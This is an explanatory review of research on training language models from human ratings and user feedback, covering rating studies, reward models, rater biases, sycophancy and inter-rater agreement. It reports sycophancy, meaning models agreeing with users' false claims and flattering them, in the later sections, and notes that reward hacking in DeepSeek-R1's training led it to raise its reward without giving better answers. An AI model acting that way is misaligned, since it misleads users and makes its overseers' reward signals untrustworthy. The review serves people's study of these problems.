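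Results were more mixed on TyDiQA, a set of questions that other researchers had collected in a similar way. Scores rose at first, then slipped slightly in later rounds. Half of the questions in the part used here have no answer in the accompanying text. The researchers think scores slipped because the system was specialising in its own users' questions, of which only 35 to 40 per cent had no answer.

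### Several rounds or one

Retraining nine times takes more work than collecting all the verdicts first and training once. In a second study, Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches, using about 800 verdicts for each.

| Training schedule | F1, all questions | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | How often it abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of about 800 verdicts | 56.6 | 60.7 | 49.7 | 25% |
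| Four rounds of about 200 | 64.3 | 56.9 | 79.0 | 41% |
| Eight rounds of about 100 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 75.3 | 41% |

Training in several rounds worked clearly better than training in one, again because of abstention, although the system trained in one round did better on questions that had an answer. The difference probably arises because users can only judge what the system does. The starting system abstained about 7 per cent of the time, so 800 conversations with it yield fewer than 60 verdicts on abstentions. After one round of retraining, the system abstains often, and the next batch of verdicts shows which of those abstentions were mistakes. Going from four rounds to eight brought no further improvement.

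Results also depended on the data a system started with. A version that began with 128 example questions instead of 512 rose from 26.7 to 55.6 per cent "correct" in five rounds. This was a larger rise than the main system's in nine rounds, but the version stayed well behind the standard one running alongside it. The best performer started with a complete dataset of questions about news articles. All of those questions were answerable, so it had to learn from users alone when to decline to answer.

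### Ratings against other training data

When accuracy rises after training on ratings, the extra training alone may explain the rise. Li and colleagues tested this with their Covid-19 system, whose accuracy had risen from 64.75 to 66.59 per cent with re-ranking by predicted rating. They trained an identical re-ranking model on the original questions without ratings, treating the known correct passage as "excellent" and random passages as "bad". Accuracy with this control was 65.98 per cent, only 0.6 points lower than with ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant.

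In the ratings' favour, the control had far more data to learn from, and a model trained on both kinds of data scored 67.97 per cent, higher than with either kind alone. With a stronger retrieval system, the advantage of ratings over the control grew to 0.8 points and became significant. But switching to that system without any ratings added 2.7 points, more than the ratings had added to the original system.

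Changes in accuracy also varied widely between sources of questions. Accuracy on Australian government questions rose by almost 8 points, while accuracy on World Health Organization questions fell by 4. Accuracy on Canadian questions rose by 2 points although nobody had rated any answers to them, so some of what the model learned carried over to them.

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), a study at Meta, compared several kinds of feedback on chatbots that search the web. Crowdworkers wrote 1,108 tasks they would like help with, such as finding small dog breeds for people with allergies. Other crowdworkers then worked through these tasks with a chatbot and said whether each reply was good. If it was not, they explained what was wrong and identified whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the results or the reply itself. They also supplied a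 better query, the relevant passage or a better reply. The researchers trained new versions of the chatbots on this feedback and had crowdworkers judge them in fresh conversations.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad verdicts, to choose among drafts | 36.1% | 53.7% |
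| Good/bad verdicts, to steer the reply word by word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step at fault | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step at fault, plus verdicts | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every kind of feedback helped, but showing where the mistake happened helped more than supplying a better final reply. The best combination added 14 points to BlenderBot 2 and 10 to SeeKeR. SeeKeR with no feedback still beat BlenderBot 2 with every kind of feedback. The two chatbots are about the same size. The main difference is that SeeKeR first writes down what it has found and then composes a reply from it, and in this case that design helped slightly more than thousands of rated conversations.

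A higher share of good replies did not always raise users' overall ratings. One method trained BlenderBot 2 on whichever of its own drafts a reward model scored highest. The share of good replies rose to 36.4 per cent, but the overall rating people gave at the end of the conversation fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5.

Feedback on one chatbot can be used to train a later one. Xu and colleagues reported that BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters, gave 64.8 per cent good replies after training that included corrections to models about a sixtieth of its size. The model it was built on gave 43.0 per cent when shown a few worked examples. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other dialogue data, so the difference cannot be attributed to the corrections alone. The researchers also trained SeeKeR on a second round of feedback. Its replies then overlapped slightly more with the reference replies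 (F1 rose from 20.9 to 21.5 on new tasks), but the researchers did not ask people to judge the result.

All three studies relied on paid workers. Real users might skip the feedback button or press it without checking the answer. They might also try to mislead the system, which none of the studies tested.

### How often people prefer the new answers

F1 and accuracy work when a question has a short reference answer. For longer answers, researchers usually ask people which of two they prefer, so the result depends heavily on what each answer is compared with.

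Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred answers from the best version, which used best-of-64 selection, to the forum's highest-voted answers 69 per cent of the time. The figure for an earlier system from other researchers was 23 per cent. In 56 per cent of comparisons, raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to those that people had researched and written with the same text-only browser.

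The 56 per cent figure is more informative because WebGPT and the human writers worked to similar instructions, wrote in similar styles and cited their sources, so raters could check both. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters with minimal instructions. Many questions on the forum also attract only a few careless answers. Imitation alone should at best produce a draw, so the researchers took the 56 per cent as a sign that ratings were essential. They concede, however, that a model trained only to imitate people might win slightly more than half the time by being more consistent than they are.

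An answer can win comparisons without being true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, 75 per cent of WebGPT's answers were true. Only 54 per cent were both true and informative, because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3, the model it was built on, but worse than humans.

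Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT and tested it on requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to do what a user asks. When the researchers put a few examples of good behaviour before each request to GPT-3, raters preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward gap fell from 1.7 to 0.9, so a well-written prompt closed about half of it without any training.

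Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 per cent of the time over those of a model trained only on contractors' written demonstrations. This harder test is a better guide to how much the comparisons between answers added. Contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

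Answers also became more factually reliable. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made something up 41 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 21 per cent. It is less certain how far these results apply to question answering, because only about 15 per cent of the requests were questions. Almost half were for new writing, such as stories.

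Both experiments predate ChatGPT. Today's chatbots have already been trained this way, so a new batch of ratings has to improve on a much better starting point.

### Complaints in ordinary chats

Users also use follow-up messages to point out faults in the previous answer, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such remarks.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They read 109 conversations closely and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used a language model to find complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two better answers to each original request, one using the complaint and one from the request alone. For comparison, it also wrote fresh answers to requests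 from randomly chosen conversations. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and more complex. GPT-4 marked the answers. These are the scores after training on the WildChat conversations:

| Answers used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
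|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, the easier test, but lowered them on WildBench, the harder one. With LMSYS conversations, the MT-Bench gain shrank for Vicuna and disappeared for Mistral, and both models again scored lower on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may therefore follow the actual instructions less closely.

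Some of the training data was also poor. In the conversations that were read closely, the automatic detector found only 36 per cent of the messages containing feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was no more reliable, because some users congratulated the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the complaints are useful and the marking is at fault. They asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A stronger model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. The large model succeeded in 70 per cent of cases without the complaint and 89 per cent with it. The small model succeeded in 26 per cent without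 it and 53 per cent with it.

The researchers then showed an automatic judge both revisions, but not the complaint, and asked which was better. For both models, the judge more often preferred the revision made without feedback. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34 per cent of cases for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. If judges are this unreliable, earlier researchers may have discarded good feedback because an automatic judge failed to detect its benefit.

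The weak point in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study is the model they used to check whether a problem had been fixed. They compared its decisions with a human annotator's on 63 real cases and got a kappa of 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the model and the annotator each said "fixed" half the time, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 89 and 53 per cent figures both depend on this checking model, as do the cases used to show that the judge was wrong. Some of those cases may not have been fixed.

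The checker also saw the complaint, so it tested whether the revision did what the user asked. A revision written using the complaint has an advantage on that test, and it would pass even if the user was mistaken.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and planted an error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. The checker agreed well with people on these answers (kappa 0.81). Simulated feedback that explained the fix raised the large model's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the small model's from 49 to 81. Vaguer feedback helped less. The small model succeeded 66 per cent of the time when the feedback identified the problem, and 60 per cent when it indicated only that the answer was wrong. The judge still missed many fixes, picking the repaired answer in 55 per cent of the large model's clear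 cases and 81 per cent of the small model's.

The judge seems to fail on the same errors as the model it judges. When Gemini 3 Flash itself was the judge, it recognised the small model's repaired answer 88 per cent of the time for errors it could have fixed unaided, but 72 per cent of the time for errors it would have needed the feedback to fix. A model that can't detect a false claim has no basis for choosing the corrected answer, and may choose by style instead.

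This probably explains why answers written with feedback did better when Liu and colleagues' reward model was given the user's complaint as well as the original request. Given only the request, the model preferred those answers in 19 per cent of LMSYS cases and 9 per cent of WildChat cases. With the complaint added, the shares rose to 48 and 44 per cent. The losses on WildBench are harder to explain this way, because there the trained models were answering new questions, with no hidden complaint.

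The two teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48 per cent that would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. They dropped the case of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, so their models may have learned to give vegan recipes to people who had not asked for them. Nobody has yet trained a model on the filtered complaints in this comparison. The 2026 study supports using a complaint to repair the answer it refers to, but does not show whether training on complaints improves answers to other people's questions.

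### Ratings beside automatic checks

A program can check the answers to some questions, for example by comparing the solution to a maths problem with the known result or by running code against tests. Since 2025, developers have relied heavily on such checks to train models to reason, which raises the question of what human preferences still contribute.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using automatic checks and no human ratings. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it did poorly at writing and general question answering. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added example conversations, a reward for sticking to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety.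 The language reward slightly lowered performance on the automatically checked tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because with more steps the model began to raise its reward without giving better answers. The "human preferences" in R1 are partly a machine's estimate, since an earlier DeepSeek model judged which answer was more helpful in 66,000 pairs.

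According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba used much the same method for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for its MiMo model. A 2026 statistical review with the same title explains that the two kinds of reward go together because an automatic check is less noisy than a person's preference but covers only a narrow kind of quality, which leaves out helpfulness, tone and style.

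These accounts describe what developers do but don't isolate the effect of preferences. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison run at the University of California, Riverside. The researchers trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The last two columns of the table below show how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed rival.

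| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half maths with check, half chat with reward model | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% | 76.3% |

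In maths and code, the source of the reward made little difference. The model trained on chat, without having its answers compared with correct solutions, nearly matched the one trained on checked maths problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model learns something about correct reasoning from preferences. On the hardest competition problems, the model trained with automatic checks did better, with 14.3 per cent of its answers correct against 11.7 per cent for the model trained on chat.

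The large differences are in chat, and they required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. With maths prompts, replacing the automatic check with a reward model added only 4 points on AlpacaEval, because there is little reason to prefer one correct solution over another. Switching to chat prompts with the same reward model added another 27 points.

Differences in length and formatting do not account for the advantage. When the Arena-Hard results were adjusted for both, the chat-trained model still won 77 per cent of the time and the maths-trained model 63 per cent. But the judge was a language model, and it may favour some of the same kinds of answer as the reward model. The maths and code scores don't have that problem, because they depend on whether the answer is right.

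## What do people reward besides correctness?

When people choose between two answers, accuracy matters most, but mainly when one is bad. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 votes from the website Arena. Users there ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and then choose one answer, declare a tie or reject both. The researchers used a language model to score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each affect the choice with everything else equal.

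A user with average tastes picks a perfect answer over an otherwise identical one scored 7 only 57 per cent of the time. The researchers' estimates imply these figures for other scores:

| Accuracy of the weaker answer | How often users pick the perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Forty per cent of the answers scored 10 and another 25 per cent scored 8 or 9. Many votes are therefore between answers of similar accuracy, so other features can determine which one people choose.

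The estimates depend on the language model's accuracy scores. A second model put 81 per cent of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) but often disagreed about those in the middle. Scoring mistakes obscure differences in accuracy between answers, so users may care about accuracy somewhat more than the table suggests. The researchers estimate that 16 per cent of users give accuracy no weight, though this share depends on their assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers.

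### Length and layout

On Arena, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60 per cent of the time. The spread of lengths suggests that one standard deviation longer means roughly three times as long. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the extra length adds 0.39 points of reward, while raising the score from 7 to perfect adds 0.29. An answer scored 7 would therefore beat a perfect one about 52 per cent of the time if it were three times as long.

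Formatting matters less than length on average, but users disagree about it more. Only 9 per cent of users prefer shorter answers. A table raises an answer's chance of winning to 54 per cent, yet 42 per cent of users prefer the answer without one. Emoji raise it to about 52 per cent, although 46 per cent of users dislike them. A reward model that learns a single score for everybody would favour tables and emoji even for the users who don't want them.

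*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 paid participants in 35 countries wrote their own questions and rated up to four models' answers to each on a scale from 1 to 100. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the question (measured with software) went with a score 3.7 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with one 1.9 points higher. Answers with one standard deviation more refusals and disclaimers scored 2.1 points lower.

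Neither study shows that people like length for its own sake. Nobody assigned lengths at random, and a longer answer may cover something a shorter one leaves out. This is especially likely in PRISM, where half the answers had 57 words or fewer. When Chen and colleagues compared pairs of answers that the same model gave later in a conversation, the advantage of longer answers fell to 1.8 points.

### Confident tone

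An answer's tone can affect whether people notice its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves.

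The crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors, and more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks are not a fully independent standard.

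Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Good texts may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone raises scores.

In a separate experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. They also showed crowdworkers some texts paired with the wrong request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch did not make the statements any less true. Their overall impression of a text seems to have affected how they judged its details. Something similar may have happened in PRISM, where participants judged longer answers to be more factual.

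Arena's users did not prefer confident answers when accuracy and the other features were equal. An answer that a language model had labelled assertive won about 49 per cent of the time against one without that label, and an answer labelled tentative won about 48 per cent. But these users were judging answers to their own questions, and the figures don't show whether tone hides errors.

### Favoured words

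Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human ratings cause this. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. One version had learned only to predict text, and the other had also been trained further, partly on people's choices between answers. "Underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words in the first version's output and 125 times in the second's. However, the second version had also learned to follow instructions, so this comparison alone can't show that ratings caused the change.

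The researchers therefore tested people's preferences directly. They selected 30 pairs of machine-written abstracts, each about 105 words long. The two abstracts in each pair had the same content, but one used many of the words that the second version favoured and the other used few. Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so the researchers recruited 400 people in such countries, mostly in Africa. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the abstracts with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

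This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test that Juzek and Ward rely on treats every rating as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, large enough that the result could still be due to chance.

Even if the preference is real, it is probably too small to explain the whole change in vocabulary. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, which at a pressure of 10 multiplies the odds of the favoured wording by 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common.

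People may also tire of a word once they associate it with chatbots. In pairs where the abstract with more favoured words included "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

### What people say they want

Asking people what they value may not show whether they reward length and layout. Before their conversations, the PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factual accuracy 89, well ahead of creativity (70) and reflecting the participant's own values (54). The survey did not ask about length, which had the strongest association with ratings.

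Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality a higher priority also rewarded it more. They first measured each quality with software, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words for factual accuracy and measuring variety of vocabulary for creativity. On these measures, stated priorities made almost no difference to what people rewarded. But most of the measures were poor. Answers with more numbers and capitalised words, for instance, hardly seemed more factual to participants.

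The researchers then replaced the software's measures with other participants' opinions of the model that had written each answer. With these measures, people's priorities did matter. Those who cared more about creativity, for example, gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. The effect was still small, as people who gave a quality one standard deviation more priority rewarded it by about 0.9 points more.

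In written comments, about 7 per cent of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24 per cent asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated answers in other conversations, including later ones.

People's explanations of their choices were less useful for this purpose. Those who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, but the reasons people gave had little to do with the features that software could measure. Someone may report choosing the more informative answer without realising that its length made it seem informative.

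Knowing what individuals said they wanted did little to help predict their choices. A model that ignored who was rating put 65.8 per cent of pairs in the right order. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better general model, without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Most participants had only about six conversations, so a longer record might reveal more.

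### Agreement with the user

OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had looked for the origin of sycophancy in ratings that Anthropic used to train its models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal.

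No single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on a response's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the most influential. People also rewarded truthfulness. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3 per cent of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

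Truth and agreement conflict when a user states something false. Researchers wrote or collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared different replies to each, including a convincing one that agreed with the user. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45 per cent of the time. The agreeing replies had an advantage because a similar reward model had picked each one as the best of 4,096 drafts.

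Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that persuasive wrong answers are hard to recognise than that people want to hear agreement.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 drafts made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the language model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so the earlier training must have contributed.

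Agreeing with a user is often the right response, for example when their claim is true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated claims that deserve agreement from those that don't. They used a language model to judge each claim's validity and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The model matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test cases.

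The researchers applied it to three collections of ratings. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, and Chatbot Arena is now called Arena. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and is meant to capture a range of values. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

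| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from claims where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the idea that people simply like flattery and teach it to models. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large. A user who wrongly blames a friend for a quarrel, for example, may prefer the answer that takes the user's side.

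Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in it. This could explain the difference between the three collections, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. However, the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

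Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but they warn that a model could learn to associate agreement with reward even from ratings of valid claims, then agree with invalid ones too. They also found that placing a short profile of the user before the question, without further training, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

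### When training increases sycophancy

A small average preference can still have a large effect on some questions. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition from the reweighting formula, in which each answer's weight is exp(pressure × reward). Take a question with a false premise and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the premise and those that correct it. Averaging the weights within each group, according to how often the starting model would give each answer, leads to

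new odds of agreeing = original odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

Training makes the model more sycophantic on that question exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average weight.

The size of the increase in agreement also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and the pressure is 4, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, whatever they were before.

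| Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 90% | 99% |

A model that is sure of the right answer rarely agrees with the false premise, so training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Even so, agreement with the false premise becomes seven times as common in the first row. An unsure model is affected far more, so the same ratings could make a chatbot much more sycophantic about an obscure point of tax law than about the capital of France.

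The exponential gives high rewards extra influence, so a group of answers with a low average reward can still have a high average weight. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1. One correction in 20 is excellent and earns 2, while the others earn 0. Corrections therefore earn only 0.1 on average, and at a pressure of 1, agreement rises from 30 to 47 per cent. But at a pressure of 4, the few excellent corrections outweigh everything else, and agreement falls to 13 per cent. A few unusually appealing agreeing answers can have the opposite effect.

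When optimisation is weak, the average reward determines whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic, but that average can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose there are ten agreeing answers. Raters prefer nine of them to a correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth, which is offensive, only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet under the Bradley-Terry model the offensive answer's reward is so low that agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than corrections. Weak optimisation would therefore make the model less sycophantic.

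Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unfounded objection, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The reward models ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better.

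The researchers then found that this gap predicts what happens when a reward model chooses among drafts from another language model. Drawing more drafts made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement had earned more, and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the language model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

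The 30 to 40 per cent figure may partly reflect style. The researchers instructed a model to be supportive in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, and they did not control for length or warmth. Some of the questions also have no false premise. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and adds that they think the answer is blue, so rewarding agreement does no harm. The reward models are also small, and companies often use much larger private ones.

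### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false premise. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy is

penalty = (1/pressure) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

If corrections already have the higher average weight, no penalty is needed. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of agreeing, so a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before training still does so afterwards. The researchers prove that this method stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training while preventing sycophancy from increasing. It preserves the raters' other preferences, such as which of two corrections is clearer, but does not remove the sycophancy the model already had.

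Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all questions with false premises. This single penalty guarantees only that sycophancy does not rise on average. The researchers have not tested either version in training. In earlier work they cite, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among drafts. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of ratings than a cruder one.

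The method must also reliably detect both false premises and agreement with them. If a detector labels a true claim false, the penalty discourages appropriate agreement, which makes up much of the preference in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data. Agreement can also be implicit, as when an answer gives only the evidence for a user's mistaken theory without endorsing it. If the detector missed such answers, they would escape the penalty, and training would favour them over open agreement.

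## How reliable are the ratings?

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells people that a passport takes ten weeks, and a third of the ratings mark the answer as wrong. Some raters may have pressed the wrong button. Many may remember the old figure of six weeks. Others may believe the figure but want to know the fee as well. The people who rated the answer may also be mostly those who dislike the passport office. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would solve only the problem of accidental presses.

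| Problem | Example | Effect of adding similar raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A rater skims the answer or presses the wrong button | The slips cancel out |
| Shared bias | Most raters remember the old figure | The wrong verdict looks more certain |
| Differences of taste | Some want two words, others a full page | The split becomes clearer but remains |
| Unrepresentative sample | Annoyed users rate more often than satisfied ones | The distortion stays the same |

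Raters can disagree because of accidental mistakes or differences in taste, and you can't tell which from a single round of ratings. Shared bias doesn't lower agreement, because the raters all make the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa, the usual version of the agreement measure mentioned earlier, corrects for this:

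kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each approve 80 per cent of answers and agree on 76 per cent. If they approved answers at random at that rate, both would approve 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25.

Kappa is so low because when one rater rejects an answer, the other usually approves it. Out of 100 answers, both raters approve 68, both reject 8, and they split on 24. Each rejects 20, and the other approves 12 of those. If each had approved half of the answers, the same 76 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

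Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from the raters and from chance. The reliability figures below are of this kind.

### How much raters agree

Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 answers to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for the quality labelled "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among caregivers and specialists who compared 400 pairs of answers about dementia care. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who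 judged the psychological depth of machine-written stories agreed far less, and the reliability of a single reader's judgement averaged 0.08.

A high published agreement figure may partly reflect which ratings the researchers kept. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released for training reward models, and reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Three to five people rated each pair, but the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five people choose at random between two options, at least three will always agree. NVIDIA's raters had six options, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The 0.89 therefore describes the filtered dataset and overstates the agreement among all the original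 ratings.

### The same person twice

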